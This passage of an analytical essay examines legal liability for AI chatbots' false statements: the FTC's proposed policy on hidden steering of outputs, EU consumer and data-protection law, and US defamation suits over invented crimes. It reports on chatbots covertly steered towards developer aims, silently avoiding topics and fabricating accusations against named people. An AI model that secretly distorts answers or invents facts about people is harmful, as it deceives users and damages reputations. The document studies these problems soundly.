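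A company's chatbot can also make promises, which raise questions of contract law. In June 2026 a BMW dealership in Toronto used a chatbot called Quinn to text a car owner. The Autopian reports that Quinn offered $27,162.79 for the car and replied that a counteroffer of $28,000 "sounds reasonable". A sales consultant then called to withdraw the offer, explaining that Quinn was an AI chatbot. The dealership later honoured the deal, so no court had to decide whether Quinn's messages bound the dealership, or whether it should have told the owner earlier that Quinn was a chatbot.

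### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** The business that offers the chatbot to its customers does, even if a contractor built it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is much less likely to owe a duty about another company's products.
2. **To whom?** In negligence, the duty is owed to a customer who reasonably relies on the answer. The EU directive protects consumers generally, and authorities or consumer groups can enforce it.
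3. **About what?** It covers the business's own products, prices, terms and qualifications, and the customer's rights.
4. **What counts as a breach?** Negligence requires a careless statement that is untrue or misleading. Under the directive, a false statement is enough if it is likely to affect a consumer's decision, however careful the business was. Omitting material information can also be a breach.
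5. **What is the remedy?** Moffatt received damages for a proven loss. European courts and authorities can also ban the statement and impose fines before anyone has lost money.

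## The US proposal to treat hidden steering of AI answers as deception

The German beauty clinic was liable for false statements about its own doctors. But a general-purpose chatbot gets questions on every subject, and European consumer law may not cover most of its answers. In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, proposed a theory that could avoid this difficulty by focusing on whether the company had misled customers about the aims it gave its AI system. Under this theory, a company that secretly steered its chatbot towards an ideological aim could be liable for deception, whatever the user had asked about.

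The legal basis is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC enforces it, and consumers cannot sue under it.

### The three-part test

The FTC explained in 1983 what it means by deception. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, a market-oriented research group, quotes the test in its comment on the proposal. The FTC has to show that:

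1. there was a representation, omission or practice that was likely to mislead consumers;
2. it was likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. it was material, meaning that it was likely to affect the consumer's decision about a product or service.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. The advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes that the agency also does not have to show that the claim deceived a particular customer. Companies must have evidence for their factual claims when they make them.

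The FTC applied this test to an AI product in its case against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The representation was the advertising, which a reasonable customer could take to mean that the service would do a lawyer's work competently. The claim was material because it was a reason to subscribe. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. It also may not claim that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC did not need to find a defective contract or judge any legal answer the system had given.

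The FTC has brought similar cases over claims about an AI-text detector, facial recognition software and a weapons scanner. None of its AI cases appears to have led to a ruling on the merits, as the technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) told the agency in March. Judges have therefore said little about how Section 5 applies to AI.

States have their own consumer protection statutes, which their attorneys general enforce. In 2026 Florida and eight other states brought consumer protection suits against OpenAI. Florida's statute requires courts to give great weight to how the FTC and federal judges interpret Section 5, so the federal test can matter in a state case too.

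To prove deception under that test, a state would have to show that OpenAI had misled customers about ChatGPT on a point that mattered to them. A wrong answer from ChatGPT would not be enough. If the case concerned accuracy, OpenAI could cite its warnings, including a statement quoted in ICLE's comment that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Those warnings would be a weaker defence if a state proved that OpenAI had misdescribed ChatGPT's safety, because they are about accuracy.

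### Two executive orders

The FTC's proposal carries out an instruction from President Donald Trump, who had already set a similar rule for the government's own purchases. Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025, barred federal agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas". The ideas he objected to included critical race theory and "systemic racism". A supplier could comply by disclosing its system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before the user's question. The order also said that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

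Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, did concern the private market. It required the FTC to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require companies to alter "the truthful outputs of AI models". Trump singled out Colorado's AI law, which he said could force models to "produce false results". The FTC had 90 days, according to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), but published its proposal on 1 July 2026, more than three months late. The commissioners approved it 2–0 (FTC, 2026).

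### What the FTC proposed

The proposal is the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law but does not create new duties. The FTC would still have to prove each case under Section 5. The comment period closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal.

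The FTC begins by arguing that AI companies have represented to their customers, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. It finds some of these representations in advertising, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". It infers the rest from the product itself, because people use AI systems to solve problems and need accurate answers to do so. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) quotes the FTC's conclusion that consumers "have no basis to believe" that the systems aim at outputs distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives.

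The FTC therefore concludes that a company probably deceives users if it steers outputs towards aims they would not expect and does not give them adequate notice. The motive is irrelevant, whether it is to make money, influence public opinion or comply with a state law. The FTC's main example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

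Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* describes another example, a system that avoids politically sensitive topics without telling users. The wrong is the silent withholding. An open refusal would be easier to defend because the user would know to look elsewhere.

The FTC accepts that AI systems serve several aims, such as being brief and clear as well as accurate. A chatbot that leaves out details because the user wanted a two-sentence answer is doing what the user asked. The FTC also concedes in a footnote that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw".

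The proposal does not cover ordinary hallucinations. The FTC attributes them to the limits of technology and resources, whereas steering results from a decision to pursue an aim that users would not expect. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), a company could still breach Section 5 by misrepresenting how often hallucinations occur. For example, a developer might advertise a 1% error rate when its own tests had found 8%.

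The distinction between hallucination and steering may be weak. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, warned that developers may eventually be able to reduce hallucinations through design choices. To some extent they already can, since training a model to guess for higher test scores, as Kalai and colleagues described, is a design choice. Users who expect accuracy might not know that a model was trained this way. The FTC could reply that a model trained to guess is still meant to give the right answer, whereas a steered model is not.

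A company can avoid liability by telling users what its system aims to do. The notice has to be prominent enough to change their expectations, so a notice "buried in terms of service", or a single notice that later advertising contradicts, may not be enough. The further the aim departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the FTC wants the notice to be.

Finally, the FTC says that complying with state law is no defence to a deception claim, and that Section 5 overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is again Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The FTC objects that the new law can still make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a product. It says a company might "suppress accuracy" to avoid this liability, and hide that it had done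 so.

### One answer with three kinds of notice

Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether a gas furnace or a heat pump would cost her less over ten years. For her house, the furnace would cost $18,000 and the heat pump $21,000. The developer wants people to burn less gas, so it has trained the model to add estimated climate damage to the cost of gas heating. This adds $5,000 for her furnace, so the chatbot tells her that the furnace would cost $23,000.

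If the developer gives her no notice, the FTC has a strong case. The developer advertises accurate answers, and a reasonable person would take $23,000 to be what she would pay. The steering is material if customers who knew about it would probably have chosen a different chatbot. They would have reason to care, because the steering may lead her to buy the more expensive heating system. The developer's good intentions would not help it. The result would be the same if it favoured gas and had trained the model to subtract $5,000.

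Now suppose the nineteenth clause of the developer's terms states that answers "may reflect our environmental commitments". Few users will read that clause, and the advertising still promises accuracy, so the FTC would probably find that the overall impression had not changed. A label under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes would not help much either, because it warns her only about accidental errors and the developer has made the figure wrong on purpose.

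In the third version, a line beside the answer explains that the $23,000 includes $5,000 for climate damage, which she would not pay herself. She can subtract it and see that the furnace is cheaper. The developer has made its point about the climate without misleading her. A vaguer line, such as "we put sustainability ahead of accuracy", might also satisfy the FTC if it were prominent enough, but she would still lack the figure she asked for.

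### Support for the proposal

Some commenters wanted the FTC to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, called the proposal an important step. The foundation argued that state-controlled media publish large amounts of free material, which influences models' answers. It asked the FTC to make companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources controlled by an adversarial government, much as people who endorse a product must disclose payment from the seller.

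This would extend the duty to cover a developer's sources as well as its aims. Compliance would be fairly easy when a chatbot searches the web and cites what it finds, but the developer would often be unable to tell which training documents had shaped a particular sentence.

Market-oriented groups supported part of the proposal. In R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer agreed that differing state AI laws burden companies that operate nationally, but opposed what they called "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. The Cato Institute also thought the FTC was right to raise free speech problems in state laws, and recommended addressing worries about accuracy through education rather than regulation. ICLE accepted that the FTC can act against AI companies for false advertising, but asked it to go no further.

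### Whether a neutral answer exists

When the FTC calls an answer "distorted", it implies that an undistorted one exists. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that language models have no such baseline. After its first stage of training, a model imitates patterns in text and is not much use for answering questions. Developers then train it further, often on people's judgments about which answers are better, so every usable chatbot reflects somebody's choices. The groups accept that a particular fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but they think it makes little sense to call a model's overall behaviour accurate, just as it would for a search engine's ranking.

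Their argument is persuasive for a question such as whether a past president was good, but less so for the homeowner's furnace, which has a price. The FTC would probably reply that it does not need a neutral model, because it would compare what the company told customers with what the company trained the system to do.

That reply requires the FTC to know what customers think the company has told them. Sayyed (2026), whose comment is partly supportive, points out that the 1983 test requires outside evidence of how reasonable consumers understand an implied claim whose meaning is not evident. A consumer survey would be one kind of evidence, but the three digital rights groups say the FTC cited none. They add that the FTC's own examples show companies promising different things. xAI advertises "unfiltered" answers from Grok, while Anthropic describes Claude as trained to be "safe, accurate,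 and secure". Customers may already understand that the two products have different aims.

ICLE also lists warnings from six chatbot providers that outputs may be inaccurate, and doubts that a reasonable consumer would expect perfect accuracy or complete neutrality. This is a good answer to a complaint about mistakes, but it doesn't fully answer the FTC's complaint about hidden aims, because a customer can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still assume that its developer is trying to avoid them.

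Commenters also disputed the FTC's assumption that correcting a system for bias makes it less accurate. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) gives the example of a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men searched for jobs more aggressively, which had nothing to do with their qualifications. Correcting for that difference would make the recommendations more accurate. Beaudet, describing a comment by the industry group Digital Chamber, makes a similar point about facial recognition, which needs fine-tuning to work equally well on black and white faces.

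Some corrections could still reduce accuracy. A credit model might predict repayment less accurately if it were adjusted to approve two groups of applicants at the same rate despite their different repayment records. Whether anyone was deceived would depend on whether the model's supplier had explained the adjustment to the lender.

### The government as a judge of truth

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech, including much false speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court heard the case of a man who had falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. The court struck down the law that made his claim a crime. The leading opinion rejected any general rule that false statements lose constitutional protection, and warned against creating a "Ministry of Truth", the propaganda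 office in George Orwell's novel *1984*.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but explained that companies engage in protected expression when they choose what to show in their main feeds. It added that it is not the government's job to decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression".

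Critics say an AI developer makes similar choices when it selects training data and decides how its model should answer. The three digital rights groups ask people to imagine a federal agency applying the FTC's theory to newspapers. Because newspapers say they report the truth and readers rely on this, the agency could make a paper with an undisclosed political slant either change its coverage or print a prominent warning.

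The FTC would likely respond, as Arnold & Porter expects, that it is acting against misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. *Alvarez* gives that argument some support, because the leading opinion accepted that the government can punish false claims made to commit fraud or obtain money. *Moody* did not concern chatbots, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that a company's use of AI to moderate posts might weaken its claim to be expressing itself.

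Much may depend on how the FTC proves a case. In the furnace example, it could rely on the developer's internal instruction to add $5,000 and on advertising that promised accuracy. The court would only need to compare the two, and the case would resemble *DoNotPay*. Without such an instruction, it would be much harder to show that an answer about the causes of poverty was distorted. The FTC would have to decide which explanation was correct, which comes close to what the Supreme Court has forbidden.

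The FTC's choice of examples strengthens the objection. It mentions "equity" and "historical injustices", which suggests that it is more concerned about left-wing steering than about other kinds. The digital rights groups contrast this with the case of xAI, which they say the FTC has never investigated. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which looks much like the conduct the FTC describes. The groups also warn that a later commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

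#### Compelled warnings

The offer to excuse companies that give notice creates a second free speech problem. Under Supreme Court precedent, the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A statement that a company has put ideology ahead of accuracy is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and Berin Szóka of TechFreedom argues that requiring it would be compelled speech. The ACLU adds that the vague standard for sufficient notice would give the FTC wide discretion over editorial decisions.

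The FTC could answer that no company has to publish a notice, since it can instead stop steering or stop promising accuracy. This argument is stronger when the company made an express promise than when the FTC has inferred one from the nature of chatbots.

The digital rights groups suggest that the government require companies to publish facts that already exist, such as the system prompt. Users could then judge the developer's aims, and no company would have to describe itself as biased. But this might not help the homeowner, because her chatbot's developer built the $5,000 into the model through training, and the system prompt might not mention gas. A specific note beside the answer would tell her more, and it would be easier to defend in court because it states a fact and a number.

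### Whether state laws conflict with Section 5

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law even if Congress has not expressly said so. This happens if a company cannot obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. ICLE gives the example of generic drug manufacturers, which federal rules prevented from changing a warning label on their own, while state law would have required them to change it. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that the federal rules prevailed.

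Colorado's new law does not seem to create this kind of conflict. From January 2027 it will cover automated systems that materially influence important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing and loans. As the digital rights groups explain, developers must document their systems, and the businesses that use them must notify the people affected. If someone sues for discrimination under existing state law, a developer can be held responsible only for uses that it intended, advertised or otherwise supported. The law excludes systems not intended for such decisions, so it would not apply to the homeowner's question about her furnace.

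The FTC's views on disclosure further weaken its preemption argument. If a prominent notice prevents deception, a developer that adjusts its hiring software to avoid discrimination can disclose the adjustment and comply with both state and federal law. The two would directly conflict only if a state required the adjustment and also prohibited the notice, and the FTC has not identified a law that does this.

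The FTC could still argue that Colorado's law obstructs Section 5 because it pressures companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. Judges may be reluctant to accept this because states have traditionally been responsible for consumer protection, and their statutes have long operated alongside Section 5. The ACLU also argues that a law against discriminatory hiring regulates conduct and does not force anyone to say something false. It adds that consumers may reasonably expect AI tools to comply with civil rights law, so compliance would not deceive them.

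The attorneys general's more basic objection is that only Congress or the courts can decide that federal law overrides a state's. They quote a 1986 Supreme Court ruling that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" against state law unless Congress has given it that power. An agency also cannot enforce a policy statement as if it were a statute. In 2008 the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce its internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast, which had been interfering with file-sharing. A federal appeals court overturned the agency's order in 2010 because the agency had not based it on any statutory duty.

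A final version of the FTC's statement could still lead some developers to change their models to avoid an FTC investigation, which is expensive even for a company that would win in court. A developer facing a claim under Colorado's law could also cite the statement in its defence, though the judge would not have to follow it.

These objections mainly concern the proposal's breadth and its treatment of state law. The three digital rights groups accept that ordinary deception law may apply to a company that secretly makes its product work differently from how the company describes it. That would cover the developer that promised accuracy and added $5,000 to the price of a furnace. It would be less likely to cover a developer that had promised nothing specific, or one whose model simply gave answers that officials disliked. Limits that developers add for safety are a less clear case, because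 users may expect some and not others.

### The five questions

1. **Who owes the truth?** The company that markets the AI system does. This can be the developer or a deployer that adapts another company's model.
2. **To whom?** The duty protects consumers, but only the FTC can enforce Section 5. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own statutes.
3. **About what?** Settled cases such as *DoNotPay* concern what a product can do. The FTC's proposal would add the aims that a company builds into its system.
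4. **What counts as a breach?** A company breaches Section 5 if it makes a material claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, whatever it intended. Under the proposal, undisclosed steering would usually qualify and an ordinary hallucination would not.
5. **What is the remedy?** The FTC can order the company to stop, and in some cases obtain money for customers. A company can avoid liability for steering by giving users a notice they will see and understand.

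## The Holmen complaint and false statements about private people

Consumer law lets the person who receives a false answer complain about it. But a false answer may do more harm to the person it describes than to the reader, and that person may never learn that a chatbot gave it. European data protection law addresses this by requiring companies to keep the information they hold about people accurate. American law mostly leaves it to defamation suits, in which people seek damages for false statements that harm their reputation.

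### An invented murder

In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*, the chatbot replied that he "gained attention due to a tragic event", and described two boys, aged seven and ten, found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim. The answer presented Holmen as their killer and added that he had tried to murder his third son and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

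None of this had happened, but the answer gave his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, as noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports. Those details would help a neighbour recognise him, and might make the murders easier to believe. Holmen said his greatest fear was that someone could read the answer and think it was true.

Nobody has established where the story came from. Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* speculates that a model trained on real cases of parents harming their children produced a story that fitted the pattern. A similar error is easier to explain. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes a chatbot that presented a longtime court reporter as a criminal, apparently because it confused him with people in the cases he had written about.

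### Accuracy, correction and erasure

In March 2025, the privacy group noyb, which the lawyer Max Schrems co-founded in Vienna, filed a complaint with the Norwegian Data Protection Authority on Holmen's behalf. The complaint relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which Norway also applies. The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including false information.

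Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and the company responsible must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 15 lets a person ask what data a company holds about him and where it came from, and Article 16 lets him have errors corrected. Article 17 lets him demand erasure in certain circumstances, for example if the company had no lawful ground for using the data. The right to erasure does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information.

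These duties apply whether or not anyone's reputation is harmed, so Holmen could complain even if nobody else saw the answer. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the defamatory output and adjust its model to eliminate inaccurate results. It also suggested a fine. Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

OpenAI could argue that it took every reasonable step. It could also appeal to ChatGPT's purpose, because accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the data. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that wrong answers in an exam script are not inaccurate data, because the script's purpose is to record what the candidate knew. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as predicting the next most likely words, which might suggest that its purpose is to produce plausible text.

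That argument would be more convincing for a short story than for an answer to Holmen's question. A task force of European data protection authorities said in May 2024 that users were likely to take ChatGPT's answers about people as factually accurate, and that warning them about errors was not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. noyb takes the same view of ChatGPT's notice telling users to check important information.

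### The wrong birth date

noyb had first raised the problem in April 2024, over a much smaller error. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was Schrems himself. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to tell him what data it held about him.

According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not make the correction. It could block answers to prompts containing the complainant's name, but only by blocking everything about him. Datenschutz notizen reports that the company's answer to his request for data covered only his user account and left out anything the model might have learned about him.

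In response to the Holmen complaint, OpenAI said it was still reviewing his case and researching ways to reduce hallucinations, according to The Decoder. By then ChatGPT searched the web when users asked about people, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer.

Regulators have moved slowly. Italy's authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, partly because of its inaccuracy. It fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, mainly over other breaches, but a Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026. The Austrian authority passed Schrems's complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European headquarters. A separate Polish complaint, under investigation since September 2023, still had no decision when TechCrunch (2025) reported on the Holmen case. Neither of noyb's hallucination complaints appears to have led to a published decision. In October 2026 noyb listed 408 of its 890 cases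 against all companies as pending.

### Why a model is harder to correct than a database

If a clinic's database has the wrong birth date for a patient, a clerk can find the entry and change it. Every letter the clinic prints afterwards will have the right date.

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, each of which affects answers on many subjects. The model therefore has no separate entry for Holmen that the developer could delete. The murder story probably never appeared in any document, so the developer could not remove it from the training data either. The model generated the story when Holmen asked his question, and might have generated a different one if he had worded the question differently.

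Researchers can alter a particular fact in a model by changing some of its weights, but the change does not spread reliably to related facts. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether edited models also gave correct answers about those related facts. For example, a model edited to say that a man has a new son should also say that the man's daughter has a new brother. The editing methods they tested often failed such checks.

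Removing information has similar limits. In 2024 Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues examined methods meant to make a model forget selected material without damaging its other abilities. The models still retained about 21% of the material on average, and 83% after the researchers compressed them, as companies often do to make models cheaper to run.

It is also hard to check that a correction has worked. If a false story appears in one answer in 200, a developer that asks the question 20 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it.

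noyb argues that Holmen cannot be sure the falsehood is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. But even retraining would not guarantee this. Kalai and colleagues' work on birthdays suggests that models tend to invent facts about people who rarely appear in the training text, so removing every mention of Holmen could leave the new model more likely to guess. Training it to say that it does not know him would probably help more.

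Data protection authorities also disagree about whether language models store personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that they do not, so the rights to correction and erasure apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, concluded in December 2024 that it varies from model to model. On Hamburg's view, OpenAI could meet its duty by reliably preventing the chatbot from giving the false answer. noyb objects that this would only hide the error, because the GDPR covers data a company uses internally as well as data it shows people.

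### The public's right to know

Correcting an error can reduce someone's privacy. To replace Schrems's wrong birth date with the right one, OpenAI would have to hold the right one and give it to anyone who asked. To avoid confusing two people with the same name, a chatbot needs more information about both of them, such as their ages and where they live. Even a true statement can breach the GDPR, for instance by revealing someone's illness without a lawful ground.

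The EU's Court of Justice has decided how to balance truth and privacy in search results, but not yet in a chatbot's answers. In *Google Spain* (2014), Mario Costeja González complained that a search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The notices were true, and the newspaper had published them lawfully and could keep them online. The court held that Google might still have to remove the links from searches for his name, because information can become irrelevant or excessive with time.

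The judges reasoned that anyone can assemble a profile of a person from scattered pages by searching for their name. They held that the person's rights normally outweigh the public's interest in finding the information that way, but may not if, for example, the person plays a role in public life.

In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two managers of investment companies wanted Google to remove links to articles that criticised their business and, they said, contained false claims. The court held that the right to inform and be informed does not extend to spreading inaccurate information if the inaccurate part is more than minor. A person who asks for removal must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, using whatever evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, but does not first need a court judgment against the publisher.

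The court also limited Google's duties. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself, and it can refuse the request if the evidence leaves the matter unclear. The person can then go to a regulator or a court. If Google knows about that case, it must warn users that the accuracy of the content is in dispute.

Holmen could probably meet this test with an official record showing no convictions. His position may be stronger than the managers', because removing a link makes an author's work harder to find, whereas correcting ChatGPT's answer about him would silence nobody. Requests would be harder to decide when the information is true but old, or when it is disputed.

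### Four ways to answer a question about a named person

A landlord asks a chatbot about Ingrid Dahl, a nurse who has applied for a flat. She went bankrupt in 2009 and has since paid her debts. Another Ingrid Dahl, in a different city, was convicted of fraud in 2022. The chatbot could look her up and verify what it finds, answer with a warning, block her name, or refuse to answer.

#### Look up and verify

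The chatbot searches the web and checks that each sentence in its answer matches a source and that each source is about the right woman. This gives the landlord the most truth, if the sources are accurate. Developers can do at least part of this checking. PPC Land reports that the judges in the Munich case about Google's AI summaries found that Google was "certainly capable of verifying" a summary against its sources.

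A chatbot that checked its sentences but not whether they were about the right person could still give the landlord a well-sourced account of another woman's fraud. To tell the two women apart, it might need the nurse's age or address. Even a perfect answer would reveal a 17-year-old bankruptcy that has little to do with whether she can pay the rent now. This response therefore reduces her privacy the most, and the *Google Spain* judges' worry about profiles applies especially to it because the chatbot writes the profile itself.

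#### Warn

A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes doesn't protect the nurse's privacy or correct any false statements about her. The landlord might still reject her to be safe, since another applicant will come along who doesn't raise the same doubts.

A specific warning is more useful. When Neowin put Holmen's question to the updated ChatGPT, the answer mentioned people named Arve Holmen with business interests in Norway, with the caveat that it was unclear whether they were the same person. A similar answer would give the landlord reason not to assume that the nurse was the fraudster, but it would still put the conviction beside her name.

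#### Block the name

In late 2024 users noticed that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as guilty in a bribery scandal. In *AI Hallucinations and the GDPR*, Christakis cites his case among earlier incidents. Hood had helped to expose the bribery, so the block suppressed the true account of his role as well as the false one. ChatGPT also could not write "David Mayer", which OpenAI said a tool had flagged by mistake.

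Blocking the nurse's name protects her from false statements and from unwanted true ones, but it also blocks answers about everyone else called Ingrid Dahl. A patient could not ask about a surgeon of the same name. The developer also has to keep a list of blocked names, and users who discover the names may guess who has complained. A short message explaining that the chatbot cannot discuss the name would at least make the refusal open, whereas ChatGPT's users saw only an error message.

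#### Refuse

The chatbot could instead decline questions about private individuals in general, and say so. This needs no list of names. It would keep the nurse's bankruptcy private and prevent a false accusation of fraud. The landlord would know to ask elsewhere, perhaps for a reference from her last landlord.

This disadvantages people with a good reason to ask. If the other Ingrid Dahl offered to invest a pensioner's savings, the pensioner would want to know about the conviction, but a chatbot might treat her as a private person because she held no public office. Truth commissions faced a related problem when they decided whether to name perpetrators.

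*Google Spain* suggests the choice should depend on the person's public role. For a politician or a surgeon, looking up and verifying the information seems best, with a specific warning if the person's identity is unclear. For someone like Holmen, the public loses little from an open refusal. Blocking seems most defensible as a temporary measure while the developer fixes a harmful error it cannot otherwise stop.

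### A radio host sues OpenAI

In the United States, a person in Holmen's position would normally have to sue for defamation. Defamation requires a false statement about him that reached somebody else, so he would have no claim over a story shown only to him. The nurse would have no defamation claim over her bankruptcy either, because it is true.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought one of the first such suits against an AI developer. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation. The summary included a false claim that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl, who served on the foundation's board, found the claim suspicious and established within about 90 minutes that it was false.

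A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. Tedone (2026) explains that it gave three independent reasons:

- a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as stating facts;
- Walters had not proved that OpenAI was at fault;
- he had not shown any damage for which he could recover money.

The disclaimers helped OpenAI on the first two points. Riehl had seen repeated notices that ChatGPT could be wrong, and he knew from experience that it invented things. AEI notes that ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the relevant period. The judge concluded that a reader in Riehl's position would not believe the accusation without checking it, and Riehl had not believed it.

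Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system that it knew would hallucinate. The judge replied that this reasoning would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been. Walters offered no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. He also did not challenge an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors. The court treated that testimony and the warnings as evidence of care.

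The judge considered Walters a public figure, so Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A private person like Holmen usually has to prove only negligence. Walters's case was weakest on damages, since he admitted under oath that he had suffered none.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, such suits have no future. It also warns that a dominant company can more or less set the industry standard by which judges assess its care. But the ruling depended heavily on what Riehl knew. Walters would have had a stronger case if the same falsehood had reached a reader who trusted ChatGPT and had seen only a small notice.

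### Two suits against Google

James Keene's suit against Google had that advantage. Keene is a former FBI informant whose memoir became a television series. He alleges that people who searched for his net worth read in Google's AI summaries that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. The summaries cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the claims.

In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let most of Keene's suit against Google go ahead. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the judge's distinction between a journalist who chooses an AI tool and receives many warnings, and an ordinary person making "a basic Google search". The judge thought many users would have no reason to open the Wikipedia page and see that it contradicted the summary, and left the factual dispute over whether they had seen a disclaimer to be resolved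 later. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that an amended complaint in October alleged further false summaries in 2026, long after Keene had told Google about the problem.

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck also says he warned Google in vain. He had sued Meta over false statements by its AI, and settled in August 2025. That October he sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs, including claims that he had raped a minor, taken part in the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol and shot a man in the leg. Google does not argue that any of the outputs is true.

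In July 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At that stage, a Delaware court asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, and assumes his factual allegations are true. Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who read the outputs. Starbuck replied that two people had asked him about such claims, and he cited output from Google's AI according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not rely on the AI's output while accusing it of constantly making things up. Adams accepted that the figure might be wrong but left the question for later.

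Both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure, so he must eventually prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that the people at Google responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. He relies partly on another supposed admission by the AI, that Google deliberately engineered it to damage people whose politics its executives disliked. Adams called the theory "sensational" but did not exclude it. The supposed admission seems weak evidence, because a chatbot that generates false claims about crimes can also generate false claims about its own design.

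Starbuck's letters may matter more. Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people responsible could have stopped them but did nothing, that would be much stronger evidence of recklessness than general knowledge that models hallucinate. Walters had no comparable evidence. The contents of the letters are not yet public, and no court has decided whether Google is liable in Starbuck's case or Keene's.

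Section 230, a US statute, protects websites from liability for what other people post, but Google did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss Starbuck's case. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, the law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer discuss why the statute does not protect a company from liability for text that its own AI generates.

If courts make developers liable for ignoring warnings, much as Germany's highest civil court did for Google's autocomplete suggestions in 2013, developers will have a strong reason to act on complaints. Many may simply block the person's name, since they cannot reliably correct one fact inside a model. That would protect a private person like Holmen. But a politician could also use complaints to remove accurate criticism, unless the developer asked for the kind of evidence that the EU's Court of Justice required in 2022.

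### The five questions

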